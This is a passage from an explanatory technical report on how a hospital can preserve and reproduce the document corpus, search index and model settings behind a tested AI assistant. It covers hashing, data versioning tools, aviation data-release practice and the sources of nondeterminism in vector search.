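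The hospital must also decide whether its corpus is an ordered list or an unordered set. If two servers store the same documents in a different order, ordinary file hashes of the two copies will differ, but root hashes computed from the sorted document hashes will match. Sorting is appropriate if order cannot affect the search. Some indexes depend on the order in which software adds the chunks, and for those the record should include the order.

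Finally, a document can have metadata that is not in its text, such as who may read it, when it takes effect and whether it has been withdrawn. The table shows what three kinds of hash would detect, and the metadata in its last column consists of these three items.

| What happens | Original file | Extracted text | Text and metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone re-saves a PDF without changing its text | Changes | Same | Same |
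| The hospital restricts a protocol to the renal ward | Same | Same | Changes |
| The hospital marks a guideline as withdrawn but keeps the file | Same | Same | Changes |
| The issuer withdraws a guideline and the hospital doesn't notice | Same | Same | Same |
| A guideline reaches the expiry date in its metadata | Same | Same | Same |

The re-saved PDF usually has a different file hash because the software writes a new modification date into it. If the hospital compared only file hashes, it might repeat a safety test unnecessarily. The text hash stays the same, provided the parser extracts the same text from the new file.

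Access rights cause the opposite error, in which search results change but every text hash still matches. After the hospital restricts the protocol, a nurse on another ward asks the gentamicin question, and the search omits without notice the document that answered it in March. Adding access rights to the hashed record catches this change but misses some similar ones. If the protocol is open to the group "renal staff" and a nurse leaves that group, the document's record stays the same. A more reliable method is to run the test from an account with a defined role and compute a root over the documents the account can see.

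Withdrawn guidelines are even harder to track with hashes. If the hospital deletes the file, the root hash changes and the auditor can see that something is missing. If staff keep the file and add a withdrawal marker, only a hash that covers the marker will change. If the issuer withdraws the guideline and nobody tells the hospital, every hash still matches, so someone has to check with the issuer.

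Expiry dates can change search results even when the documents and their metadata stay the same. If the search software excludes guidelines after their last valid day, a guideline that expires on 31 May can appear in a March search but not in the same search on 1 June. The test record therefore needs to include the date that the software used, and anyone repeating the test must be able to set that date.

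### Kept files, deleted files and recipes

A published hash is most useful when the files still exist. *TopVenues* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) presents a corpus of 9,925 bibliographic records, nearly all with abstracts, for researchers who review the cybersecurity literature. Reviewers normally assemble such a collection by searching publishers' websites, and the same search may return different results a few months later. *TopVenues* instead distributes the collection as a single database file with a SHA-256 hash. Barbieri and colleagues put new papers and corrections into a later release with its own hash and never silently rewrite a published snapshot, so anyone can rerun the paper's counts on the original records.

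A team member also compared 200 abstracts with the publishers' versions to check the text's quality, and found that 168 (84%) were complete and free of stray text. Most of the failures came from the USENIX Security conference, where only 34% passed because the software had copied just the first paragraph of longer abstracts. The team has corrected the software but left the truncated abstracts in the released snapshot so that its hash remains valid.

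That was the right decision for a record of evidence, because the published results came from the truncated text. It also shows that a matching hash proves little about the text's quality. If the hospital's parser had dropped the contraindications from a drug monograph before 1 March, the damaged text would still match its hash in June. The hash also doesn't show where the text came from. In *TopVenues*, 8,525 of the 9,911 abstracts match the logs or cached responses the team kept from its sources, ignoring whitespace differences. The other 1,386 have no surviving evidence of their source, although the same hash covers them too.

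Sometimes the hospital cannot keep a document, for example because a licence expires or a patient's data must be deleted, but it can still keep the hash. If the publisher later supplies a copy from its archive, the hospital can use the hash to check that it is the file from March. Until then, nobody can read the document or rerun the test with it, because a hash cannot be turned back into a file. If one document out of 50,000 is missing, the other 49,999 can still be checked by using the old hash in place of the missing file in the Merkle tree. But if the missing document is the gentamicin monograph, the hospital no longer has the most important source for the dosing questions.

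Outside readers cannot check content hashes while the files are private. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), for example, lists hashes of files in a repository that is not yet public. Readers will be able to check the files against the list after the planned release.

A third approach is to hash the script that builds the corpus. Levy and colleagues compared RAG systems on collections of about 5,000 to 200,000 documents, and the configuration that ranked best at 5,000 was no longer best at 200,000. The result therefore depends on the collection, but the files of the scaled corpora are unavailable. The paper instead gives the SHA-256 hash of the script that built them, the random seed (42), and a pinned release of BEIR, a public set of search benchmarks. Levy and colleagues say that rerunning the script produces identical bytes, apart from the order of the documents on disk.

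This is a favourable case for a recipe because the sources are public and the script only has to select documents from them. Even so, without a hash of the output, nobody can confirm that a rebuilt corpus matches the original, or tell which of two differing rebuilds is right. The team could have solved this by computing a root over the sorted document hashes while the files existed. The root would have taken 32 bytes and would not have depended on the order of the files on disk. The script is also available only on request, and the appendix calls it build_scaling_corpus.py in one place and build_100k_corpora.py, the script with the published hash, in another.

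Instructions for rebuilding a document collection identify it much more reliably when they include a hash of the result. *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?* (2026), a study of Tagalog, downloads its texts from fixed, versioned addresses and records a SHA-256 hash of the content it receives. If a download fails, the program stops and does not substitute another source. Someone who repeats the study can compare hashes to check whether the texts are the same, but cannot recover the original texts from a hash.

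Recipes fail most obviously when their sources change. In July 2026, Barbieri and colleagues looked up 200 records from their May snapshot in two live scholarly indexes. Semantic Scholar returned 163 abstracts, of which 145 closely matched the snapshot, and OpenAlex returned 161, of which 120 did. A script using either service would have built a noticeably different corpus. Recipes can also fail when the sources stay the same. A new version of a software library may draw a different random sample from the same seed, and a neural network that reads scanned pages may not produce the same text twice. The Tagalog study does not guarantee bit-for-bit identical results from its models, because some of the arithmetic had no deterministic version on its hardware.

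To repeat the March test, the hospital needs copies of the March files, because a script can't reliably rebuild the corpus. A script that downloads the current national guidelines will fetch the June version if run in June, and no script can recreate protocols that pharmacists edited by hand.

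## Version control and snapshots of a changing collection

The hospital could copy its whole corpus into a folder labelled 1 March, which would be enough for one test. But to reconstruct the corpus behind any particular answer, it would need a new copy after every edit, and each copy would be nearly identical to the one before. Version control software keeps the full history but stores an unchanged document only once.

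A version is one state of one document, such as the seventh edition of the gentamicin monograph. A snapshot is the state of the whole corpus at one moment, so it holds one version of each document. A release is a snapshot that somebody with authority has approved for use from a stated date. A backup is a copy for recovering from an accident such as a disk failure. Backups make poor evidence because IT departments usually overwrite them after a few weeks, and the nearest one may date from the night before the test.

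### Keeping versions without full copies

DVC is a tool that works alongside Git, a version control system, to track data files. DVC's *Internal Directories and Files* describes a store in which each file's name is the hash of its contents, so files with the same contents share one stored copy. For a folder, DVC also stores a manifest, which is a short list of file names and hashes. Git keeps only a small pointer to the manifest.

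If a pharmacist corrects the renal dosing protocol, DVC stores the corrected file under its new hash and writes a new listing with one changed line. The old and new listings share the other 49,999 files. The hospital's 500 daily changes would add about 50 MB and a new listing, compared with 5 GB for a full copy. This saves space only if the documents are in separate files, because DVC would have to store a complete new copy of a single large database file after every edit.

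DVC currently supports only MD5 for identifying file contents, which is a weakness because an ordinary computer can produce two different files with the same MD5 hash in seconds. If a dishonest supplier submitted such a pair, DVC would treat the second file as one it already had. The hospital can guard against this by keeping its own list of SHA-256 hashes.

lakeFS, which manages files in cloud storage, organises history into commits and branches. A commit is a saved snapshot, and a branch is a line of work that people can edit separately. A new branch starts with references to the existing files, and the software writes a new file only when somebody changes one. This is called copy-on-write. Pharmacists could prepare a month of edits on one branch while the assistant continues to search another.

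Databases can keep history in their rows. Instead of overwriting an old row, the software records when it stopped being current and adds a new one:

| Document | Version | Visible from | Visible until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renal dosing protocol | 3 | 12 January | 14 April |
| Renal dosing protocol | 4 | 14 April | |
| Dosing alert | 1 | 2 March | |
| Sepsis protocol | 5 | 3 February | 20 May |

To reconstruct the collection as of 1 March, the database selects the rows visible on that date, which are version 3 of the renal protocol and version 5 of the sepsis protocol. The same query for 1 June returns the dosing alert and version 4 of the renal protocol.

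Apache Iceberg, a format for large tables, similarly lets users query earlier versions of a table, a feature known as time travel. According to its *Maintenance*, every write to a table creates a snapshot that users can later query or restore.

### How a pinned snapshot becomes unreadable

Old versions take up space, so these tools come with clean-up programs. A clean-up can delete files that a pinned snapshot still needs.

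By default, lakeFS keeps everything forever. lakeFS's *Garbage Collection* explains how an administrator can set a retention period for each branch, counted from the day somebody deletes or replaces a file. Its example gives the main branch 21 days. After the clean-up removes expired files, the old commit still exists and its identifier still works, but reading one of the removed files returns the error "410 Gone".

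Suppose the hospital applied the 21-day rule and recorded only the identifier of its 1 March commit. By 1 June, the clean-up could have deleted every March file that staff replaced before 11 May. If the 1% of files changed each day were random, about 25,500 files would be missing, or half the corpus. If staff kept revising the same 500 documents, only those 500 would be missing, and a spot check of 20 random files would include none of them about 82% of the time. Those 500 would be the files that staff revise most, which may well include the dosing protocols.

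lakeFS doesn't delete a file that is in the latest state of any branch, so the hospital could protect the March corpus by creating a branch for it and leaving that branch alone. But lakeFS also advises users to remove stale branches because they prevent the deletion of old files. An administrator who follows that advice could delete the evidence while tidying up.

Clean-up in Apache Iceberg removes whole snapshots. The project recommends expiring old ones regularly, and its sample code expires any more than a day old. Delta Lake, a rival format, can leave a misleading history because its log of changes can outlast the data files. Databricks' *Remove unused data files with vacuum* gives a default of 30 days for keeping the log, whereas Microsoft gives a default threshold of 7 days for deleting the data files, so the log may describe a version from 20 days ago that nobody can read. If a feature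 called predictive optimization is on, this deletion runs automatically.

The remedy is to give the tested snapshot a name and its own retention period. Apache Iceberg's *Branching and Tagging* recommends tags for snapshots that an organisation needs for audits, and a tag lasts forever unless the user sets a limit. The limit is easy to get wrong. In one of the guide's own examples, the text describes keeping weekly snapshots for a month, but the command below it keeps them for seven days.

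The hospital should also test whether it can restore the snapshot by reading every file and comparing its hash with the manifest. If it uses Delta Lake, it should restart the servers first, because Databricks warns that the servers may still hold temporary copies of files the clean-up deleted.

### Checkpoints in ContextNest

General version control tools track files but do not record whether a guideline is approved or whether an AI system may use it. Sulpovar and colleagues propose ContextNest, a design that records both for documents that AI agents read. Each document is either a draft or published, and agents receive only published ones. In the governed mode, someone other than the author must approve a version before it is published. The default mode does not require this and approves new documents on creation.

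Every document has a history in which each entry's hash depends on the one before:

cₙ = SHA-256(cₙ₋₁ : hₙ : n : editor : time)

Here n is the version number, cₙ is the chain hash of version n, and hₙ is the hash of what the software stored for that version. To save space, the software stores the full text of version 1 and every tenth version, and only the changes for the versions in between. It rebuilds version 17 by applying seven sets of changes to version 10.

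Suppose the renal dosing protocol has five versions and somebody secretly alters the dose in the stored copy of version 3. Then h₃ no longer matches, and neither do c₃, c₄ and c₅. Backdating the edit or changing the editor's name has the same effect. However, Sulpovar and colleagues acknowledge that a person with write access can also modify the hashes. If that person recalculates every later hash, the altered history will be consistent again. Only a hash that the hospital had sent to its auditor before the change would expose it.

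Separate document histories don't show which versions were current at the same time. ContextNest therefore creates a checkpoint, a snapshot of the whole collection, each time anybody publishes a document. The checkpoint lists the version and chain hash of every published document, and its own hash depends on the previous checkpoint. With 500 changes a day, the hospital would create 500 checkpoints daily, each listing 50,000 documents. Sulpovar and colleagues had not yet tested how the design performs on large collections.

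A reference to a document can be floating or pinned. A floating reference leads to the latest published version. A pinned one includes a checkpoint number, so "renal-dosing@1200" means the version that was current at checkpoint 1200, which might be the protocol's third version. Floating references suit everyday use, since a nurse should get the current protocol. Repeating the March test requires every reference, including links between documents, to use the same March checkpoint. Otherwise a March guideline could lead the assistant to a June protocol.

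Some information never enters the collection as a document, such as a live list of drug shortages that the assistant might check. In ContextNest's original design, the log stores a hash of the live result but not the result itself.

A newer part of the design, which Sulpovar and colleagues had specified but not yet built, would keep a staged copy of the result, along with its source, the time and the person who triggered the request. The copy would be hidden from other sessions unless they requested staged material. A steward, the person responsible for that part of the collection, could make it a permanent document or protect it from deletion. Otherwise, the software would delete it after 30 days by default and keep only its hash. Sulpovar and colleagues say staging lets an auditor reconstruct the evidence six months later, but this would require a longer retention period or a steward who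 acted in time.

### Old versions in search results

Keeping old versions creates another risk, because the search software may retrieve them. The purchasing agent's index contained both the replaced policy and the current one. Sulpovar and colleagues tested this kind of failure on a small collection of invented company documents. They wrote outdated versions of six documents, each contradicting the current version on five facts, and asked one question about each fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the 30 questions and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers.

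| Search method | Correct answers | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ContextNest tags, current documents only | 29 of 30 (97%) | 215 |
| Keyword search, current and old versions | 28 of 30 (93%) | 655 |
| Keyword search, current documents only | 27 of 30 (90%) | 725 |

Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, so fewer of them means a cheaper prompt.

In one answer, the model confidently described an old error format for the company's programming interfaces after the search returned the archived standard. This shows the hazard of keeping old versions in the index, but the totals don't show that removing them makes answers more accurate. With keyword search, the model got one more question right with the old versions in the index than without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

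The comparison with ContextNest is also uneven. For a question about what counts as a severe incident, a query for documents tagged "runbook" and "incident" was certain to return the right one, while both keyword searches missed it. But a nurse asking about gentamicin does not supply tags, so a person or program would have to choose them, and the experiment did not test how often they would choose correctly. In an earlier run of ten questions without outdated documents, keyword search answered nine correctly and tag queries answered eight.

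Sulpovar and colleagues warn that they designed the 30 questions to provoke this failure, that the documents were artificial and similar in style, and that nobody had compared the AI grader with human graders. They present the results as a demonstration of how retrieval can fail, not as a benchmark. They also disclose that the company PromptOwl owns ContextNest and that Sulpovar, who designed and ran the experiments, has a financial interest in PromptOwl. The other three authors report no such interest.

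The hazard comes from where the tools put old files, so it does not depend on these results. ContextNest keeps its history in folders beside the current documents, and DVC's store is inside the project folder by default. Indexing software that reads everything under the top folder will read the old files along with the current ones. The hospital can avoid this by building the live index from an explicit list of current versions and by denying the live search service access to the archive. To repeat the March test, it can index the March files on a separate system that nurses cannot reach.

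### Stored queries in research data

Scientists had a similar problem with databases that change after somebody publishes a result from them. In 2015 the Research Data Alliance, an international organisation that promotes data sharing, issued recommendations on how to cite such data. *Precise, Actionable Reference to Dynamic Data* (Rauber and Parsons, 2025) presents the revised version, which has 12 recommendations. Under these recommendations, the database saves the query that selected the data, along with the time and a hash of the result, instead of a copy of the data.

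This requires records like the rows in the table above, with timestamps that show when each change became visible in the system. If a pharmacist signed a protocol on 20 February but uploaded it on 3 March, it was not in the corpus on 1 March.

The hospital could store the query "all published documents that a nurse on the renal ward may read", with the date and time of the test on 1 March and a hash of the result. In June, the database can run the query as of that time and compare the hash of the result with the stored hash. It can also run the query on the current data and list what has changed. The permissions need timestamps too, or the March query will apply June's access rights.

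Each stored query has a permanent identifier. If somebody runs the query again and the result has changed, the database assigns a new identifier. Otherwise, it keeps the old one. This could reduce the daily alarms caused by a manifest of all 50,000 documents. If the hospital stores a separate query for its gentamicin documents, the identifier changes only when one of those documents does. But like the version check on a manifest, it would miss a new document outside the group.

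Rauber and Parsons also reject dividing data versions into major and minor, as software developers do, because the importance of a change depends on how someone uses the data. Removing one wrong value may be trivial for one study and make another impossible to reproduce. They allow labels such as "stable", but only as notes attached to a version. The hospital can likewise record every edit in the same way and note in a separate field which edits it judges to need a new test.

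The recommendations firmly oppose saved copies as a substitute for stored queries, because copies waste space and are hard to manage, and nobody can cite new data until the next copy is ready. These objections are strong for a scientific database in which thousands of researchers each select a different subset, but weaker for a hospital that tests one corpus a month. A stored query also works only as long as the database does, and a clean-up or a faulty upgrade can damage the current data and the history together. The recommendations permit copies as an extra precaution, which seems worth the added storage and management for a corpus that supports a safety claim.

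If the organisation has to delete a record permanently, the query will return a different result, which won't match the stored hash. When operators move the data to a new system, they also have to move the stored queries and check that these still return the same results. ISO 690, the international standard for references, recommends this approach, and several data repositories have adopted at least part of it.

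Rauber and Parsons advise against using similarity scores in stored queries, because the results may depend on the software and its numerical precision. For an AI assistant, this means that a stored query can identify the documents it could search on 1 March but can't reliably reproduce the five passages that a similarity search would have returned from them.

### Navigation databases in aviation

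Aviation has long relied on data that changes constantly and can cause accidents if it is wrong, such as the databases of routes, runways and radio beacons used by aircraft navigation systems. ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, says that pilots, air traffic controllers and flight management systems all have to work from the same information. It therefore uses a common calendar called AIRAC, in which planned changes take effect on fixed dates. These dates are 28 days apart, according to Airservices Australia's *Document amendment calendar*.

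ICAO rules allow planned changes that matter to operations to take effect only on set dates. National aeronautical information services send out the changes at least 42 days before they take effect, so that users receive them at least 28 days before. Everyone therefore knows which data will be current on a given day, and suppliers have time to check it.

Aviation regulators assess how a supplier produces its databases instead of approving each new one. The FAA's *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016) explains the US approach and is based on an industry standard called DO-200B (ED-76A in Europe). The FAA examines a supplier's data quality requirements and its procedures for meeting them. If they are satisfactory, it issues a letter of acceptance, and airlines can then load updates without a new approval each time. Without such a letter, an update counts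 as a change to the approved equipment if an error in the data could affect safety. The most direct alternative is to approve the database as part of the aircraft installation, but the FAA doesn't expect this to work well for databases that change more than once a year.

The requirements cover accuracy, resolution, assurance level, timeliness, completeness, traceability and format. The assurance level sets how much checking the data needs, based on the harm an error could cause. Of the two types of letter, Type 1 covers the supplier's process, and Type 2 also confirms that the data is compatible with particular equipment.

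After receiving the letter, a supplier has to report safety-related errors within 72 hours and audit its whole process at least once a year. Every database must come with a release statement that gives the letter's current status and lists any known departures from the agreed requirements. The airline remains responsible for ensuring the data is good enough for its intended use.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a similar scheme. According to its *FAQ n.96112*, suppliers need a certificate if their databases affect the safety of certified aircraft equipment. EASA's *Aeronautical Database Suppliers* describes a Type 2 certificate that, like the American letter, covers the process and the specified equipment.

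Lufthansa Systems FlightNav's *Statement of ARINC 424 Type 1 Database Release* covers cycle 2607, the seventh of 2026. In it, the company certifies that the data came from national authorities and that it produced and checked the data under the applicable rules. The statement has its own tracking number and cites the company's certificate, EASA.AOA.DAT.014. EASA's *Service Provider Certificate* (2026) has the same certificate number and names the same company. The certificate is valid only while the company complies with the rules, so anyone relying on the statement should also check the certificate's current status.

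### A release cycle for text

The hospital could adopt much of this. If it collected routine edits into a release every 28 days, it would test one set of about 14,000 document changes instead of 500 changes a day. It could close each release a week before its effective date and use that week for the safety test. The release statement could list the hash of the snapshot, the test results, the names of the reviewers and any known faults.

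Releasing the corpus on a fixed schedule means it is always somewhat out of date. If each release is tested for a week and then used for 28 days, its routine content would be between 7 and 35 days old. That delay may be acceptable for a reworded protocol, but not for a drug recall. Aviation sends pilots separate notices, called NOTAMs, about urgent and temporary changes. The hospital would need a similar way to release urgent corrections. It would need to run a short test of the affected questions and give the corrected corpus its own snapshot and release number.

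Aviation's approval of a process is harder to transfer to a hospital's documents. Engineers can specify how accurate a runway's coordinates must be and have software check them, but no comparable test can establish that a paragraph about kidney function is complete or clear. Navigation equipment also has a defined function, so its manufacturer can state what data that function requires. Nobody can write an equally exact requirement for documents that a language model will read in unforeseen combinations, so the hospital needs to test every release as well as audit its review process.

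A hospital lacks aviation's coordinated sources. In aviation, national authorities announce planned changes weeks in advance, and under the FAA guidance a supplier that uses official government data does not have to validate it again. A hospital takes documents from drug manufacturers, guideline bodies and its own staff, who publish on different dates and check their work to different standards. It has to set its own cut-off date, and some guidelines will change during the week of testing.

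## Why the search index must be frozen along with the documents

Suppose the hospital restores all 50,000 documents from 1 March and every hash matches. Staff cut them into the same million chunks, build a new search index and ask the gentamicin question again. The five passages they get may still differ from the five in March. Most large indexes sacrifice some accuracy for speed, so a search can miss relevant passages, and which ones it misses depends on how the software built the index.

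### Exact and approximate search

The simplest method, exact search, compares the question's embedding with the embedding of every chunk and keeps the k nearest. With the same embeddings, the same distance measure and a fixed rule for ties, it always gives the same list. The work grows in proportion to the number of chunks. With a million chunks and embeddings of 1,024 numbers, one question takes about a billion multiplications.

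Approximate search examines only a small part of the collection. The usual measure of its quality is recall, the share of the true k nearest chunks that it finds. If it returns four of the five nearest gentamicin passages and one that is slightly further away, its recall is 80%. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular open-source toolkit that offers both exact and approximate search. The paper treats approximate methods as the basis of fast search above about 10,000 embeddings, but notes that exact search is sometimes the best option.

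### HNSW graphs

The most popular approximate index for medium-sized collections is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which Malkov and Yashunin (2016) introduced in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World graphs*. It is a network in which each chunk has links to some of the chunks near it. The software adds the chunks one at a time:

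1. It draws a random number that sets the highest layer the new chunk will occupy. Every chunk is in the bottom layer. With common settings, about one in 16 is also in the layer above, and one in 256 in the layer above that.
2. It searches the existing network for the new chunk's neighbours. A setting called the construction effort controls how many candidates it considers.
3. It links the new chunk to a fixed number of these neighbours, often 16. If a neighbour now has too many links, the software drops some of them.

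A search starts in the top layer and moves to whichever linked chunk is closest to the question, until no link leads any closer. It then continues from the same chunk in the layer below. In the bottom layer, the software keeps a list of the closest chunks found so far and stops when the nearest unexplored chunk is further from the question than every chunk on the list. The length of this list is the search effort. A longer list improves recall but slows the search.

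The links depend on which chunks were already in the network when each new one arrived. Adding the same million chunks in a different order gives a different network, in which a search may stop before it reaches the right passage. The random layers also make the network differ between builds unless the software starts its random number generator from a recorded value, called a seed. When several processor threads add chunks at once, the order can also depend on their timing. *ParlayANN* (2023) describes how to build these networks in parallel and get the same result every time.

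The order in which embeddings are added to the index can affect recall more than the slight difference Malkov and Yashunin expected. In Elliott and Clark's *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (2024), recall changed by 12.8 percentage points when the embeddings were deliberately sorted by the complexity of the data around them, and by up to 8 points when categories of product images were added in different orders. In *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026), shuffling one dataset raised accuracy by about 2 points on average, while shuffling another that had no meaningful order raised it by only 0.12. The hospital would probably load its documents folder by folder, which is more like adding products by category than shuffling them.

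### IVF clusters

An IVF (inverted file) index sorts the embeddings into clusters. The usual method, k-means, picks K starting points at random and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each point to the average of its cluster and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. Different starting points can lead to different clusters. For each question, the software searches only the P clusters whose centres are nearest to the question's embedding.

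Douze and colleagues estimate the work for N embeddings in clusters of equal size:

comparisons = K + P × N / K

Searching ten of the 1,000 clusters in an index of a million chunks takes about 11,000 comparisons instead of a million, but it can miss passages near the edge of a cluster. A passage about gentamicin and kidney failure might belong to an antibiotics cluster in the March index and a dialysis cluster in a rebuilt one. A search that covers the antibiotics cluster but not the dialysis cluster would find the passage in March and miss it after the rebuild, even though the passage is equally close to the question both times.

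### Numerical precision and hardware

The embeddings can also change slightly when computers store them with 16 bits per number instead of 32, as they often do to save memory and time. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) shows that this can turn different similarity scores into ties. In the 16-bit format BF16, for example, scores of 0.8012 and 0.8021 both become 0.80078. If two passages have those scores and only one can take fifth place, an irrelevant detail such as their order on disk may decide which one the model reads.

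Hardware can change search results because processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) tests a system that checks device documents against regulatory guidance. Moving the system to a different GPU model changed the embeddings of all 337 documents and the retrieved passages for 126 of 776 assessments. Some of those changes may have come from the text, because the system also read the scanned pages of ten documents differently on the new GPU. A second machine with the new GPU model produced exactly the same results as the first, so the changes came from the GPU model and not the individual machine. The system used exact search, which evidently doesn't prevent this kind of change.

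### When repeated searches agree

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, built a testing framework called ReproRAG to measure how consistent retrieval is. They used passages from MS MARCO, a public collection for search research. In one experiment, they computed the embeddings once, fixed the random seeds and the number of threads, then built each index and ran the same queries five times. Exact search, IVF, HNSW and a method based on random projections each returned the same results in the same order every time. Neither running the searches on a GPU nor dividing the collection among four computers made a difference.

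They also ran three embedding models five times at each precision. Each model's embeddings were identical across the five runs, and changing the precision altered them only slightly. Suzuki, however, found that with one common way of serving the embedding model, the embeddings of nearly every document changed when two jobs ran at the same time. A server that processed one text at a time avoided the problem.

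Changing the embedding model had a much larger effect than changing the precision. Wang and colleagues used exact search on 5,000 documents and compared the top 50 results from each pair of models. On average, the lists shared only 43% to 54% of their documents.

Another experiment tested how search results change as a collection grows. Wang and colleagues indexed about 7,920 documents, ran 100 queries and saved the top 50 results for each. They then added about 1,980 documents to the same index without rebuilding it and ran the queries again. On average, 79.3% of the original results remained with HNSW, 80.6% with IVF and 80.4% with random projections. With HNSW, the share for individual queries ranged from 64% to 92%. The results that remained always kept their original order.

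These figures are close to what we would expect even with a perfect index, if the new documents were as relevant as the old ones. The original documents made up 7,920 of the final 9,900, or 80%, so they would fill about 80% of the new top 50. The unchanged order is also unsurprising, because adding a document does not change the distance between a question and any other document. The experiment therefore measures the effect of new content and gives little evidence of a fault in the indexes.

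By the same rough arithmetic, if 1% of the hospital's chunks were new and as relevant as the old ones, about 5% of questions would have at least one new passage among the five retrieved (1 − 0.99⁵). If 20% were new, about two-thirds would. A new passage doesn't necessarily change the answer, as Ning and Li found when they enlarged their corpus.

### When repeated searches disagree

Sulpovar and colleagues got a very different result when they tested ContextNest, their design for managing approved documents. They generated 1,060 documents by adapting ten templates to 106 invented services, so the collection contained, for example, 106 similar guides to reversing a software update. They asked each of 50 questions 20 times, retrieving three documents each time. Tag selection and keyword search gave the same results every time, but with embeddings and HNSW, the results varied for 40 of the 50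 questions.

Agreement was measured with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of documents two lists share divided by the number of distinct documents across both. For example, two lists of three documents that share two score 2/4, or 0.5. The average score was 0.611, and the lowest for any question was 0.210.

Sulpovar and colleagues rebuilt the index after every five runs and shuffled the documents each time, which may explain why their results seem to contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who found that HNSW repeated its results perfectly. Twenty runs make 190 pairs. If each of the four indexes served five runs and always returned the same documents for the same question, 40 of those pairs had to match, so no question could score below 40/190, or about 0.21. The lowest score is almost exactly that, which suggests that the four indexes returned completely different documents for that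 question. On the same assumption, the average agreement between different indexes was about 0.51, or roughly two shared documents out of three. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rebuilding an index can change its results, but not that one unchanged index gives varying results.

Two other choices, a low search effort and near-identical documents, made disagreement more likely. Sulpovar and colleagues call their settings realistic for production, but they used a search effort of only 4. In Elliott and Clark's survey of search systems, the lowest fixed default was 10, and others were 16, 40, 100 or more, although a few systems used the number of results requested. The near-identical documents gave each question many close competitors, so a search that stopped early could easily return the guide for the wrong service. Hospitals also have near-identical documents, such as adult and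 children's protocols for the same drug.

Suzuki's experiments support this explanation. Suzuki kept 4,977 chunks and their embeddings fixed, rebuilt the indexes in several ways and checked whether 33 questions still returned the same six passages in the same order. The table shows how many questions had unchanged results. The library hnswlib is the reference version of HNSW, and Elasticsearch is a widely used search engine.

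| How the index was rebuilt | hnswlib | Elasticsearch vector search | Suzuki's exact search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order, one thread | 33 | 30 | 33 |
| Reverse order | 5 | 26 | 33 |
| Sorted by hash | 15 | 27 | 33 |
| Several threads or writers at once | 24–29 | 27–30 | 33 |

The hnswlib results used the default search effort of 10. When Suzuki raised it to 100 or more, every rebuilt index returned the same results as exact search for all 33 questions. An index of a million chunks may need a higher setting. The hospital can find a suitable one by running its test questions with both exact and approximate search and increasing the effort until the results match. Suzuki works for the company that sells the system with exact search, but the pattern fits the other two studies.

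Keyword search is not always stable either. It gives more weight to rare words, and the software may measure rarity separately in each part of a divided index. When Suzuki split the Elasticsearch index into three parts, only 3 of the 33 keyword rankings stayed the same.

### Variation in the model's wording

Even with identical passages, a language model may give a different answer. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model choose the most probable next token every time, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why this often doesn't remove the randomness. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic. The resulting rounding differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses, after which the rest of the answer may diverge.

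Some software can make a model's output independent of the batch. Suzuki used vLLM to run an open model, Gemma 4 31B, and sent it 70 prompts five times each from eight senders at once. With this feature on, all five outputs matched for every prompt, but the run was 18% slower. With it off, the text varied for 58 prompts and the verdict for five. According to vLLM's documentation, *Reproducibility*, results are reproducible only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. Customers of commercial models have less control. Suzuki tested 14 commercial services, and all gave different outputs for at least one repeated prompt, while 12 changed a verdict.

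In other systems, search causes most of the variation. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examines AI-generated search answers on Reddit by repeating the same queries. For small communities, 74.8% of repeated answers were nearly identical when the system retrieved the same posts, compared with 0.01% when it retrieved different ones.

The hospital can separate the effects of the search from those of the model if it saves each test question's retrieved passages and complete prompt. In June, it repeats the searches and compares the passages with those from March. It then sends the saved March prompts to the model several times. Any differences among these answers come from the model, because no new search is run.

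### What a retrieval manifest should list

A retrieval manifest lists the documents and everything else that can change the search results. For the hospital's 1 March test, it might contain the following entries.

| Part of the system | What to record |
|---|---|
| Documents | Merkle root of the 50,000 documents |
| Chunks | Parser version, chunk length and overlap, Merkle root of the chunks |
| Embeddings | Model version and file hashes, numerical precision, GPU model, serving software, hash of the stored embeddings |
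| Index construction | Index type, library version, number of links or clusters, construction effort, order of insertion, random seed, number of threads |
| Finished index | SHA-256 hash of the saved file or files |
| Search | Search effort or number of clusters searched, k, distance measure, rule for ties, filters, user's role, date used for expiry checks |
| Keyword search, if used | Rules for splitting text into words, scoring settings, number of parts in the index |

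Mihajlovic (2026), in *UAE GovTrust Scope Filtering Gains and Routing Failures*, tests searches over 22 summaries of public services in the United Arab Emirates. The paper records the exact versions and SHA-256 hashes of the models, every software package and the type of processor. The searches use 32-bit numbers, one thread and exact comparison, and ties go to the document whose identifier comes first. A fresh installation on the same machine reproduced all 1,320 original rankings. This was an easy case, with very few documents, no approximate index and no change of hardware.

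The study also shows that a search can be reproducible and still give bad results. One method combined a keyword ranking with an embedding ranking. When an Arabic question shared no words with the English summaries, the keyword ranking listed them by identifier, and those meaningless positions affected the final result. After Mihajlovic excluded summaries with no matching words, the number of correct first results rose from 52 to 64 out of 72.

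Like the list of documents, these entries need separate evidence showing they came from a search that actually ran, such as a cryptographic proof of correct search.

### Keeping the index or rebuilding it

The hospital should keep the built index for every test it relies on and copy that file to the live service. With a million chunks and 1,024 32-bit numbers per embedding, the embeddings take up about 4 GB, and the HNSW links add little. Rebuilding from the manifest is a useful check, but it is less reliable than keeping the file, because three of Suzuki's 33 questions gave different results in Elasticsearch even after a rebuild that followed the same steps.

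A saved index preserves only part of the search, because the software must compute an embedding for each question. If a supplier withdraws the embedding model, the hospital can no longer search the March index with new questions. It can still repeat the March test if it saved the embeddings of the test questions. It should also keep the text chunks, since an index may contain only embeddings and identifiers.

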